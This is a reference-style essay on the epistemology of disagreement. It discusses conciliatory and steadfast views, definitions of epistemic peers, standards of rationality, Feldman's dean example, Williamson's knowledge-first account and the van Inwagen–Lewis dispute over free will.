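# Can both sides of a disagreement between equals be rational? Conciliatory and steadfast views

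## The question and the terms it depends on

The epistemology of disagreement is the part of the theory of knowledge that asks what people should believe when they learn that others who are no less able or informed disagree with them. Its examples range from religion and politics to trivial matters. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), you remember the piano in your childhood home standing in the living room, while your sister remembers it in the den. She lived in the same house, is honest, and remembers such things about as well as you do. There is a fact about where the piano stood, so you cannot both be right.

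People often end an argument of this kind by saying that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, describes students of his who took this attitude to religion. The theists and atheists among them kept their own views and regarded the opposing views as reasonable too. He rejects the relativist reading, on which each view is "true for" the person who holds it, because that only restates that people believe different things. Either the theists or the atheists are mistaken about whether God exists, but the mistaken side can still be reasonable. Lougheed (2021), in *Are There Empirically Informed Solutions to the Problem of Religious Disagreement?*, likewise holds that two opposed judgments cannot both be true, and treats whether both can be rational as a separate question.

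The saying is easy to defend when the two people have different information. In Feldman's example, Early and Late both hear a six o'clock forecast of rain. Early goes to bed, and Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. The next morning they disagree, and each is reasonable. Once Late tells Early about the revised forecast, it is much harder to see how Early could reasonably still expect rain. Feldman therefore asks whether two equals who have shared their evidence can both be reasonable when they disagree, and whether one of them can reasonably keep a belief while granting that the other's opposite belief is reasonable too. The answer to the first question could be yes and the answer to the second no, since two people might both be reasonable without either being in a position to say so.

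### Confidence, evidence and the two camps

In the simplest sense, two people disagree when one believes a claim and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgment. Much of the literature instead uses credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Two people with credences of 0.9 and 0.6 then count as disagreeing, even though both think the claim is more likely true than false. Differences of taste fall outside the subject, and so do verbal misunderstandings. In Feldman's example, two people argue over whether John went to the bank, but one means a riverside and the other a financial institution.

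First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as an old photograph of the living room would if you and your sister disagreed about where the piano stood. Higher-order evidence concerns how well you or others have judged the first-order evidence, such as learning that you have mixed up the rooms of that house before. Authors define the distinction differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* treats no definition as uncontroversial. The same evidence can also be both kinds. Your sister's memory is testimony about where the piano stood and a sign that your own memory may have failed. When two people reason from the same documents, the other person's opinion matters most as higher-order evidence, because it adds no new document.

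Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, divides views on how much you should respond to such news into two camps. On the conciliatory view, or conciliationism, learning that an equal disagrees usually requires you to move your confidence towards theirs. The strongest version is the equal weight view, on which the other person's opinion counts for as much as your own. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, illustrates it with a couple who disagree about whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy or Portugal. If one has a credence of 0.8 that it was Italy and the other 0.4, the usual way of giving equal weight is to split the difference, so both end at 0.6. They average their confidence, not the content of their beliefs, so neither has to conclude that they went somewhere between Italy and Portugal.

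On the steadfast view, you may rationally keep your confidence unchanged. Kelly defends a strong form of this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He argues that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, an equal's strong disagreement does not by itself make it less rational to keep your belief. He adds that holding firm may sometimes be the only reasonable response. Kelly later moved to a position between the steadfast and conciliatory views. According to Christensen, the two sides are divided over whether you may use your own reasoning about the disputed question when you judge how seriously to take the other person's answer. Conciliationists hold that you may not, a principle they call Independence.

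### Who counts as a peer

Both camps agree that you should normally defer to someone clearly better placed than you to answer a question correctly, and need not defer to someone clearly worse placed. They disagree about epistemic peers, people who are as well placed as you. Philosophers have defined "epistemic peer" in at least three ways.

Kelly took the term "peer" from Gary Gutting, who used it for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly added a condition about evidence. On his definition, two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments bearing on it, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He means approximate equality. Two people can count as the same height for ordinary purposes even if a fine enough instrument would show a difference, and Kelly thinks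 the everyday standards for comparing intelligence are similarly loose.

Even so, King (2012), in *Disagreement*, doubts that many real disputants qualify. He imagines two veteran metaphysicians with similar training who have discussed their differences at conferences and by letter. They know many of the same arguments but not all, so they do not have the same evidence. If intuitions and experiences also count as evidence, having the same evidence is even harder. King does not conclude that people can ignore disagreement. It is often unclear who is better placed, and that is itself a reason for doubt. The *Disagreement* entry compares this with weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which of two people is heavier, you should decide much as you would if they weighed the same.

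A second definition requires only that two people be equally likely to get the answer right, not that they match in evidence and virtues. Frances, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, lists factors that affect this likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, so a sharp but hurried reader and a slower, more patient one could be peers in this sense but not in Kelly's.

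On the third definition, someone is your peer if the two of you are equally likely to be right given that you disagree. The *Disagreement* entry describes Danny and Janice, who do their mathematics homework separately and compare answers. When their answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. Before hearing Janice's answer to the next problem, Danny should think that, if she disagrees, she is as likely to be right as he is. The entry contrasts them with someone who is very confident that the planet is warming and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is about as likely as they are to judge the matter correctly. If asked to suppose that Taylor denies the warming, this person would be 95% confident that Taylor is the one who is wrong. Taylor is therefore a peer in overall likelihood of being right, but not under the third definition.

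That contrast depends on the word "about". Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and both people give one. The cases in which both are right add the same amount to each person's overall chance of being right. If the overall chances are exactly equal, the cases in which only one is right must therefore divide evenly, and each person has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. The Taylor case is possible only because the overall chances differ slightly. Say you expect to disagree with Taylor on one in 100 such questions, and to be right in 95% of those disagreements. Over 10,000 questions, you would disagree on 100, and you would be right on 95 of those and Taylor on 5. Your overall record would be better by 90 questions, or 0.9 percentage points, so most people would call the two records about equal. The whole gap comes from the cases where you disagree. The third definition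 is therefore the most informative of the three for someone who has just learned of a disagreement.

### Must one side have a false reason?

Kelly quotes the nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that when his judgment conflicts with someone else's "there must be error somewhere". "Error" can mean a false belief or a fault in the reasoning behind it, and a short argument seems to lead from the first to the second.

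An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose your sister reasoned that the piano stood wherever your mother gave lessons, and that your mother gave lessons in the den, so the piano stood in the den. Her argument is valid, but the piano was in fact in the living room, so at least one of her premises is false. Either the lessons took place elsewhere, or the piano did not stand where they took place. In any dispute where one person affirms a claim and the other denies it, whoever is wrong either argued invalidly or started from a false premise.

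Much ordinary reasoning, however, does not aim at validity. For example, you might believe your lottery ticket will lose because the draw is fair and only one of the 1,000 tickets wins. Those reasons make your belief 99.9% likely to be true. But if your ticket wins, your belief was false even though all your reasons were true.

Your reasoning did not need a hidden premise such as "whatever is 99.9% likely will happen". Someone might add that premise to save the argument, since it would make your reasoning valid and is false, as the argument requires. But you knew it was false, because you knew that some ticket would win even though each one was 99.9% likely to lose. A more cautious critic could say that you should have believed only that your ticket would *very probably* lose, which was true. However, few memories, forecasts or reports from other people are 99.9% reliable, so anyone who followed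 this advice consistently would have few plain beliefs left about such things.

The lottery also shows that having the true belief does not mean having the better reasons. Suppose your brother was sure the ticket would win simply because he wanted it to. He was right and you were wrong, but only you reasoned well. Christensen makes a related point about a person who makes two mistakes in an inference and reaches the right answer because the mistakes cancel out. The evidence may even support the resulting belief, but the person does not hold it rationally.

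The false-premise argument applies even less to credences. If one partner has a credence of 0.8 that they went to Italy and the other has 0.4, neither credence is false in the way that "we went to Italy" is false. We can say at most that one or the other fits the evidence badly. Even for outright beliefs, the argument does not show which party is wrong, and both may be, since the piano may have stood in the hall.

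### Three standards of rationality

Whether a person with a false premise can be rational depends on how strict the standard of rationality is. The division into three standards below is this reference's own, and so are their names.

Under the strictest standard, the *true-reasons standard*, a belief is rational only if the reasons it rests on are true, or known. Frances similarly describes knowledge as getting it right for the right reasons. The true-reasons standard is slightly weaker than that because it does not require the belief itself to be true, so the lottery player's belief meets it.

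On the *correct-support standard*, the evidence a person has must in fact support the belief, though some of what they rely on may be false. The nearest position in the literature is evidentialism. Feldman (2009) states it in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement* as the thesis that a person is justified in believing something if and only if their evidence, on balance, supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats evidentialism as the default conception of justified belief. Feldman argues that disagreement needs no special rule, because the other person's opinion is more evidence to weigh with the rest.

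On the *loose standard*, a belief is rational if the person formed it carefully and in good faith and it fits with their other beliefs, even if their reasoning contains a mistake they haven't noticed. Frances describes a familiar sense of "reasonable" that is close to this. Suppose a sheltered child hears from every adult she trusts that people who reject the family's religion are ignorant or brainwashed. Hardly anyone would call her unreasonable for believing those adults, who have been reliable about many other things.

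The standards come apart in simple cases:

| Believer | True reasons | Correct support | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lottery player who expects to lose, and wins | passes | passes | passes |
| The sister, if a usually reliable aunt told her wrongly that the lessons were in the den | fails | passes | passes |
| A careful person who adds up a column of figures and misses a carried digit | fails | fails | passes |
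| The brother who expects the ticket to win because he wants it to | fails | fails | fails |

Only the brother, who fails all three, has a true belief.

Two people who disagree can both pass even the strictest test if their evidence differs. Early's reason for expecting rain was that the six o'clock forecast predicted it, and the forecast did predict it. If two people have the same evidence, both can still meet the loose standard quite easily. Whether both can meet the correct-support standard depends on whether one body of evidence can support opposite answers, which defenders of uniqueness deny and permissivists accept.

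Everyday English distinguishes "rational" from "reasonable", though philosophers writing on disagreement tend to use them interchangeably. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) found that news writers tend to use "the" with rational decisions and "a" with reasonable ones, as if several decisions could be reasonable but only one rational. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) found that people see both as careful thinking, but associate the rational kind more with rules and the reasonable kind more with context.

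### A rational belief and a rational response

All three standards apply to a belief a person holds. Whether the person responded well to new information is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. In the *Disagreement* entry's example, Jack hears a bump in the night and decides that there is an intruder in the house. This belief is irrational, because he has three cats and two dogs and the old building is full of noises. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is a sensible response to the new information given what he already believes, but it leaves him with another irrational belief.

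News of a disagreement works in the same way. Suppose wishful thinking has given you a credence of 0.9 that the piano stood in the living room, when your memories and the family photographs support only 0.2. Your sister's credence is 0.1, so you split the difference and move to 0.5. On the equal weight view, you have given her opinion the right weight, but 0.5 is still higher than your evidence warrants because you never corrected the original mistake. Christensen stresses that conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, and is not a way to correct every earlier error. A conciliationist can therefore approve of your move from 0.9 towards 0.5 and still call your final credence irrational.

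## The dean on the quad: can a false reason make a belief rational?

In an example of Feldman's, you and a colleague are at a window above a university quad. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, which would not be unusual, but your colleague seems to see nobody. Your eyesight is about equally good, and each of you knows that the other is honest. Feldman thinks that until one of you speaks, you are reasonable in believing that the dean is on the quad, and your colleague is reasonable in believing that nobody is. Then you mention the dean, and the two of you discover that you disagree. Feldman argues that you should both now suspend judgment, because either you are seeing things or your colleague is missing something, and neither of you has any idea which.

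Before the conversation, the case resembles that of Early and Late, who had heard different forecasts. But Late's forecast was newer, so sharing it settled what they should both believe. When you and your colleague share what you see, nothing shows that either observation is better.

### Why Feldman thinks both should suspend judgment

Feldman holds that peers who have shared their evidence cannot both be reasonable when they disagree (his answer to Q1), and that neither can reasonably keep a belief while granting that the other's is reasonable too (his answer to Q2).

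Feldman uses the dean case to answer the objection that people can never share all their evidence, so perhaps what each person cannot share justifies that person's belief. You can tell your colleague what you see, but you cannot share the experience of seeing it, and some philosophers think the same is true of insights they cannot put into words. Feldman replies that evidence of evidence is evidence. When your colleague reports an empty quad, you learn that someone with good eyes has had the experience of seeing an empty quad, and that is evidence for you too. Both of you now have evidence on both sides. Your own experience differs only in being yours, and Feldman sees no reason to trust it more on that account. He answers Q2 in the same way. If you grant that your colleague has good evidence that nobody is there, you grant that such evidence exists, and you have to take it into account in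 your own belief.

Someone might answer yes to Q1 and no to Q2. Perhaps each of you can reasonably conclude that the other's eyes are at fault, so that both beliefs are reasonable even though neither of you thinks they both are. Feldman objects that a belief about whose eyes are at fault needs evidence like any other. If you know that your colleague left their glasses at home, you can say so, and then you should both rely on what you saw rather than what your colleague saw. If neither of you has such evidence, you should both suspend judgment.

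He doesn't extend this to every dispute. In his view, someone who believes in astrology after looking carefully at the evidence has made a mistake, and the other side may hold firm. Suspending judgment still leaves people free to act. Feldman imagines two travelers at a fork that their map does not show. Each has to pick a road without grounds for believing it is the right one. Likewise, if you need the dean's signature, you can go down to the quad without believing you will find him there.

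Suspending judgment need not mean having a credence of 0.5. Suppose the dean is on the quad 30% of the time at this hour, and each of you has a 1% chance of missing him when he is there and a 1% chance of seeming to see him when he is not. Suppose also that your errors are independent. Before you talk, your credence that he is there should be about 0.98 and your colleague's about 0.004. After you talk, the two observations cancel, and you should both return to 0.3, the credence you would have had without looking.

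In real life, though, people probably overlook someone more often than they hallucinate someone. If the chance of missing the dean is 5% rather than 1%, you should both end at about 0.67, which is closer to your original view than to your colleague's. So Feldman's verdict depends on his stipulation that neither of you has any idea who has the problem. His answer to Q1 holds up better, since you would both still end up agreeing with the changed numbers in place.

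### Did the mistaken person have a reason?

Feldman leaves open who was right. Suppose the quad was empty and you were mistaken. Did you have a reason for your belief before you spoke?

If asked, you would probably have said that you could see the dean. That was false, because he was not there. You could have said only that it looked to you as if the dean was there, which was true. Comesana and McGrath, in *Perceptual reasons*, distinguish two theories that match these answers. According to factualism, the reasons we get from perception are facts about the objects we perceive. According to phenomenalism, they are facts about our experiences. Factualism has trouble with illusions and hallucinations, where the objects are not as they appear or do not exist.

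The choice between these theories affects how strict the true-reasons standard is. If your reason was how things looked to you, you were like the lottery player who expects to lose and then wins. Your reason was true and made your belief very probable, but the belief was still false. If your reason was that you could see the dean, you were more like the sister whose aunt told her wrongly where the piano lessons took place, because you both started from a falsehood.

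Alvarez argues that reasons are facts and rejects a mixed view on which some reasons are facts and others are false beliefs. She writes mainly about reasons for action but thinks that much of what she says applies to belief. On a view like hers, if all you had to go on was the claim that you could see the dean, you had no reason for your belief, though you thought you did.

Others allow false reasons, because people can act rationally on false beliefs. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Juan Comesaña's book *Being Rational and Being Right* discusses a friend who offers you a marble that looks like candy. You can rationally act on the belief that it is candy. Yet everything you know, and your experience of seeing something that looks like candy, are compatible with its being a marble. Comesaña thinks this is a problem both for the theory that evidence is knowledge and for the theory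 that evidence consists of experiences or facts about them. He holds that experience can make a false claim part of your evidence.

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, allow "reason" more than one meaning. They split Bernard Williams's example of a man who takes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic into two versions. In the first, the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman has served it to the man, who ordered one. In the second, it looks and smells like petrol and is in a car mechanic's garage. In both versions the facts count against drinking and the man's beliefs count in favor of it, but his evidence counts in favor only in the first. Fogal and Worsnip think that being reasonable, as opposed to merely having beliefs that fit together, is most plausibly a matter of responding to evidence-based reasons. In their view, no ordinary sense of "irrational" applies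 to the man the barman has fooled. At the window you are like that man, and you would be like the man in the garage only if you insisted that a plainly visible lamp post was the dean.

### Evidence as knowledge, and excuses

The strict side accepts that you did nothing foolish but denies that this made your belief justified. Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, holds that your evidence consists of the facts you know. Since nobody can know a falsehood, nobody has false evidence. Before the conversation, your colleague's evidence included the fact that the quad was empty. Because the dean was not there, your evidence included at most the fact that he seemed to be. The two of you therefore had unequal evidence, although neither could have noticed.

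Part of Williamson's case is that this account suits science. The evidence for a well-confirmed theory is normally on public record, available to any trained person who looks it up. It doesn't consist of facts about scientists' minds.

Williamson's second thesis is that a belief is fully justified if and only if it constitutes knowledge. This is stricter than the true-reasons standard, which the lottery player's false belief met.

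A belief can still be more or less close to justified, and Williamson measures this by its probability on what the person knows. Calculating that probability means taking all the possibilities with their initial probabilities, discarding those that conflict with what the person knows, and scaling up the rest until they total 1. Your colleague knew that the quad was empty, which rules out every possibility with the dean on it, so the probability of an empty quad was 1 for them. You knew only how things looked. With the 1% error rates above, the probability that the dean was there was about 0.98 for you, so your false belief was close to justified but not justified.

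What you did have, Williamson says, was a good excuse. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, explains the idea by separating three ways to defend someone from criticism:

- A justification shows that the person had sufficient reason for what they did or believed.
- An excuse concedes that they did not, but shows that nobody should blame them, even though their ability to reason was intact.
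- An exemption shows that their ability to reason was missing or impaired, as in young children or people under the influence of certain drugs.

Someone who pumps poisoned water to a household without any way of knowing about the poison has an excuse but no justification. Littlejohn stresses that an excuse requires good conduct. If you could have expected to slip and took no precautions, the slip does not excuse you. A person whose ability to reason is intact escapes blame only by using it well, so Littlejohn regards being rational as the mark of an excusable belief.

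Littlejohn would therefore call your belief about the dean rational but deny that it was justified. His main opponent, Stewart Cohen, treats "reasonable" and "rational" as near-synonyms of "justified", and thinks the idea of a rational belief that lacks justification makes no sense. So part of their disagreement is about words. If Littlejohn is right, the strict side can accept that both people at the window were rational before they spoke, and deny only that both had justified beliefs.

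### The deceived twin

The main objection to the strict side uses a more extreme mistake than yours. Imagine a twin whom a demon has deceived since birth by giving them exactly the experiences you have had. The twin shares all your beliefs, seems to remember what you remember, and reasons as you do. You know that you have hands, but the twin may have none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, many philosophers are convinced that the twin knows nothing about the outside world but is no less justified than you are. Descartes's demon raised the doubt that any of us knows anything about the outside world, whereas the new problem assumes that we do.

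Cohen and Keith Lehrer first raised it in 1983 against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. It applies equally to Williamson's view, since the twin's beliefs are not knowledge. It also threatens the claim that evidence is knowledge. If that claim is true and people should match their confidence to their evidence, you should be more confident than your twin that you have hands, although neither of you could detect any difference between your situations.

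Williamson and Littlejohn reply that we are mistaking an excuse for a justification. Critics answer that the twin is plainly doing better than a victim of brainwashing, the standard example of someone who is merely blameless. Littlejohn agrees that the two differ, but says that the brainwashed person has an exemption, while the twin, who reasons excellently, has an excuse.

Littlejohn also argues that our good opinion of the twin cannot prove the critics' point. A careful person can break almost any rule that requires you to do something in certain circumstances, because they can have strong evidence that the circumstances obtain when they do not. We will still think well of how this person reasoned, so our good opinion cannot show that they followed the rule. A critic might respond that rules for belief are special because they depend only on what is in the believer's own mind. Littlejohn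 answers that people can have misleading evidence even about their own pains and beliefs. His argument weakens the appeal to the twin, but it doesn't show that belief requires knowledge or truth. He accepts that showing this needs separate arguments about which rules govern belief.

The twin case is persuasive if you assume that you are equally justified in any two situations you cannot tell apart. Williamson attacks this assumption. Imagine a long row of photographs of the quad in which the figure in the middle changes by tiny steps from the dean into a lamp post. You cannot tell any photograph from the next one. If the assumption were true, you would be as justified in believing that the last photograph shows the dean as in believing that the first one does, which is absurd. The critic can fall back on a weaker principle, that you are equally justified when the appearances are *exactly*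 the same, which still covers the twin. Williamson then asks why appearances should matter so much if the explanation is no longer that people cannot tell the cases apart.

In a reply published with Williamson's essay, Dougherty and Rysiew test the distinction on a more ordinary case. You receive a perfect forgery of a permit to explore protected land, and you walk past the "No Trespassing" signs. After half an hour, a patrol officer spots the forgery and escorts you off the land, but does not prosecute you. Dougherty and Rysiew think it is natural to say that you were justified in crossing. On Williamson's account, you only had an excuse. The officer's behavior fits either description. It makes sense to escort you out because you had no right to be there, and to let you go because you had acted sensibly. Everyone in the debate accepts both judgments, but they disagree about which one the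 word "justified" expresses.

Kent Bach instead distinguishes between a justified person and a justified belief. A person can be justified in believing something even if the belief itself is not justified, just as a careful builder can put up a house that falls down. On this view, you and your twin are equally justified as people, but your beliefs are justified and your twin's are not. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that if you are justified in believing something, it follows that your belief is justified.

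The strict side also has to explain which mistakes qualify for an excuse. Williamson proposes that you have an excuse if you did what someone with a general disposition to believe only what they know would have done. Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, discusses a counterexample from Jessica Brown. Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and both fail because they misjudge the drive. Anna has driven the route regularly, has never needed more than an hour and allows an hour and a half, but a freak pile-up blocks the whole town. Bertrand hardly ever drives there and persuades himself by wishful thinking that half an hour will do. If Bertrand is normally a careful believer, then he has the right disposition despite this lapse, and he has an excuse on Williamson's proposal just as Anna does.

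Heil's repair requires a specific way of gaining knowledge, such as looking or generalizing from long experience. Anna passes this test and Bertrand does not. You would pass too, since you formed your belief about the dean by looking.

This repair may weaken the strict side's argument. To show that such conduct provides only an excuse, Williamson relies on cases in which someone meets his condition but still has an intuitively unjustified belief. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, argues that a more careful statement of the condition excludes those cases, so Williamson needs another reason for saying that such conduct provides only an excuse. Heil's repair excludes Bertrand in the same way, leaving people like Anna, whom most of us would already have called justified.

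### Appearances as evidence, and honest mistakes

Evidentialists can count your belief about the dean as rational without appealing to excuses, if they count appearances as evidence. Dougherty and Rysiew defend a view of this kind, on which experience is our most basic evidence. If you feel cold and conclude that it has turned colder, the feeling is your evidence, and it would make no sense to ask you for further evidence that you feel cold. So before the conversation, you and your colleague each had a belief supported by your own experience.

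They describe a sailing trip to show that private experiences can settle disputes. You think you see a dolphin jump. The friend closest to you also sees something, but it looks too small to be a dolphin. Another friend thinks there is a white cap on top of it, and a third agrees. Together, these experiences make it more likely that you saw a wave. At the window there are only two of you, and your experiences conflict. A third person with good eyes would probably break the tie.

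The everyday use of "rational" is looser still. Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. You might have reasoned that whatever you can see on the quad is on the quad, that you can see the dean on the quad, and that he is therefore on the quad. This argument is valid, but it is unsound because you could not see him. Many people would still call it rational if you made it in good faith, took reasonable care to avoid mistakes, and withdrew it once someone showed you the error. The last condition makes most sense as a willingness to withdraw the argument, because otherwise whether you were rational at noon would depend on what you did later.

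Feldman considers a similar standard, on which a belief is reasonable if the person is trying to be sensible and makes no obvious blunders. He finds it far too lenient, because beliefs that rest on confusion or on a misreading of the evidence would count as reasonable. He accepts that peers who have shared their evidence can easily have reasonable disagreements in this weak sense, but he thinks his students meant something more favorable when they called each other reasonable. The requirement of care does rule out some beliefs, including Bertrand's guess about the airport and the belief of the man drinking petrol in the garage.

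### Before and after the conversation

The table assumes that the quad was empty. For the correct-support standard, it counts appearances as evidence.

| Standard | You, before talking | Your colleague, before talking | You, if you keep your belief afterwards | Your colleague, if they keep theirs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reasons | fails if your reason is that you can see the dean, passes if it is how things look | passes | fails | passes only if they still know |
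| Correct support | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Loose | passes | passes | usually fails | usually fails |

Before you talk, you can both be rational by any of the standards, as long as the true-reasons standard counts how things look as a reason. Afterwards, you still have a true reason, that the dean seemed to be there, but your colleague's report cancels the support it gave your belief.

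On the loose standard, you fail afterwards because your beliefs no longer fit together. You think that your colleague is honest and sees as well as you do, and that you have no idea which of you is wrong, yet you still believe the dean is there. The condition about withdrawing errors does not settle the matter by itself, because your colleague's report shows only that one of you has made an error. If you went down and found the quad empty, you would learn that the error was yours. But you might honestly and carefully reach the mistaken conclusion that you had the clearer view. Your belief would then fit with your others, and you could keep it and still pass.

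The hardest person to judge is your colleague, who was right. If evidence is knowledge, then as long as your colleague knows that the quad is empty, the probability that it is empty is 1 on their evidence, whatever you say. If hearing you destroys that knowledge, they lose that evidence too and should suspend judgment, as you should. The claim that evidence is knowledge does not by itself settle whether hearing you destroys it. If the knowledge survives, your colleague should hold firm while you should suspend judgment, even though you both learned of the same disagreement.

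Williamson can accept this result because he thinks people are not always in a position to know what their evidence includes. But neither of you could use it to decide what to do. At the window, you would have said just as sincerely as your colleague that you knew what you saw. If you both tried to follow the rule "hold firm if you know", you would both hold firm, and you would be wrong about the dean.

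## Van Inwagen and Lewis on free will: private insight and self-trust

Two people who disagree about whether the dean is on the quad can go and look. Kornblith, in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* (2010), points out that philosophers who have argued for years can't settle their disagreement so easily. They have already examined the arguments carefully, and they know that many others take each side. If they should suspend judgment, they will have to do so for a long time, and about most of their philosophical beliefs.

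The best-known case is the disagreement about free will between Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, two American metaphysicians. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, including every choice anyone makes. Free will, in this dispute, is the ability to do something other than what you actually do. Van Inwagen thinks that nobody has free will if determinism is true (incompatibilism), while Lewis thought that people could have it even then (compatibilism).

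Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), writes that Lewis understood perfectly every argument he could offer, and was a philosopher of "truly formidable intelligence". So he could not explain Lewis's view by ignorance or lack of ability. He kept his own view anyway and believed he was justified in doing so, though he admits he does not know how this can be. His best guess is that he has some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. It would have to be incommunicable, since he had done all he could to communicate it and Lewis still disagreed.

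Van Inwagen adds that this guess may be wrong. He is confident only that there is some good answer, because otherwise he would have to become what he calls a philosophical skeptic, someone who has listened to many philosophical debates and never declared a winner. He says he knows of no philosopher like that. Kornblith concludes that philosophical beliefs held against the disagreement of peers are typically unjustified. Van Inwagen's reasoning will not persuade him, because a conclusion can be true even if every philosopher finds it unwelcome.

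### Clifford's rule

Van Inwagen brings up Lewis to discuss a rule of the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's main example is a shipowner who stifles his doubts about his ship and lets it sail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* explains that Clifford thinks the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely.

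Van Inwagen complains that people use this rule against religious belief and almost never against anything else. Suppose an archaeologist believes an object from a Neolithic tomb played a part in a fertility rite, while a rival, Professor Graves, believes people used it to wind flax. If the evidence supports the archaeologist, why hasn't it convinced Graves, who knows it just as well? The same question arises for most beliefs about philosophy and politics.

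Van Inwagen asks the critic of religion what counts as evidence. If evidence has to be public, like the evidence in a courtroom or a laboratory, it doesn't support most philosophical and political beliefs either. If it did, opinion on those subjects would be far more uniform. But if evidence can include an insight that nobody can put into words, the critic cannot be sure that religious believers have no such insight. The critic therefore can't condemn religious beliefs for lack of evidence and spare philosophical and political ones.

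That leaves open the possibility of condemning all of them. Van Inwagen accepts that nothing he has said shows Clifford's rule to be wrong. He says he is convinced that some philosophical, political and religious beliefs are justified, but he does not argue for this.

### Second thoughts

Van Inwagen returned to his disagreement with Lewis in *We're Right. They're Wrong* (2010). He still thinks some evidence is private. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how. Mathematicians are often certain of a result that they can prove only later. So perhaps a "neural quirk" lets him see that one proposition follows from another, while Lewis, whose mind worked just as well in general, missed it.

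In the end, van Inwagen finds it hard to believe that he has an insight Lewis lacks, because he disagrees with able philosophers about many things besides free will. If the same quirk makes him right every time, it looks more like a superior mind than a quirk. If a different quirk is responsible each time, it is quite a coincidence that he has them all. Suppose he is in 20 such disputes and has an even chance of having the insight in each. If the disputes are independent, the chance that he has it in all 20 is less than one in a million. Someone who claimed a private insight on only one question would not face this problem, but an even chance of being right is still not enough for belief.

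If van Inwagen had no private insight, he and Lewis had the same evidence, and he concludes that either both were rational or neither was. He won't say that neither was, but he imagines Clifford's ghost objecting that they can't both have been. The ghost argues that if the evidence did not direct Lewis away from compatibilism, it did not direct van Inwagen toward incompatibilism. Something other than evidence must then be producing van Inwagen's belief, and as far as the truth is concerned he might as well toss a coin. Van Inwagen admits that he is unwilling to listen to the ghost but can't answer it. An answer would have to show that the same evidence can make opposite beliefs rational.

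### A nine-step defense

In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called van Inwagen's position a clear case of bias. He described Lewis as much smarter than van Inwagen, which van Inwagen had not conceded. One reader pointed out that the two men were in the same position, so the post could just as easily have warned against disagreeing with van Inwagen.

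Hanson made the same charge against the philosopher Phillip Bricker, who goes further than van Inwagen. Bricker calls himself an "epistemic chauvinist". He thinks he can know something even if another person with the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning believes the opposite, so he needs no private evidence. He replied to Hanson that bias is objectionable in people who refuse to examine the arguments against their views, and that he had examined the arguments against his own at length.

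A later post on the same blog, *Reasonable Disagreement*, sets out an argument on van Inwagen's behalf. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Philosophers do not agree on many important philosophical questions.
2. The beliefs they can communicate to each other do not adequately explain why.
3. So there must be beliefs that they cannot communicate, which are insights when they are true.
4. There is no reason to think that philosophers are irrational.
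5. Van Inwagen and Lewis are each justified, given the evidence each of them has.
6. Each has examined everything he knows to be relevant.
7. The evidence behind a justified philosophical belief includes states that are either incommunicable insights or errors that the person cannot tell apart from insights.
8. Nothing that the two men have been able to tell each other has led either to discover that one of his apparent insights is an error.
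9. So they can reasonably disagree.

Step 7 matters most. Suppose it seems obvious to van Inwagen that you can't act otherwise if the distant past and the laws of nature already settle what you will do, and it seems obvious to Lewis that in the relevant sense you can. One of them is wrong, but his mistake feels to him exactly like an insight. If he reasons impeccably from it, he has done nothing irrational, even though his reason is false.

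Before van Inwagen and Lewis compare their views, the two stricter standards give the same verdicts as in the window case. Only the one who has made an error can fail, and only on the true-reasons standard. Both easily pass the loose standard, because they were careful and listened to each other's objections for years.

Steps 2 and 3 are weaker than they look. Van Inwagen remarks that a philosopher may agree with a former teacher about everything. If people tend to pick up their views from their teachers, that would explain much of the disagreement without any insights on either side.

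The argument also has a gap before its conclusion. According to step 5, each man's belief is justified by his evidence, but that evidence now includes the other man's disagreement. Step 8 is correct that their discussions have not shown which apparent insight is the error, but the discussions have shown that there is an error somewhere.

### Is your own hunch more likely to be right?

Hanson pressed this point in the comments. He uses "hunch" for an influence on belief that is hard to communicate but feels as if it has something sound behind it, and "insight" for a hunch that points toward the truth. Van Inwagen starts with a hunch and can reasonably presume that it is an insight. When he learns that Lewis disagrees, he has to conclude that Lewis has a contrary hunch. Van Inwagen's hunch is no more likely to be the insight just because it is his own.

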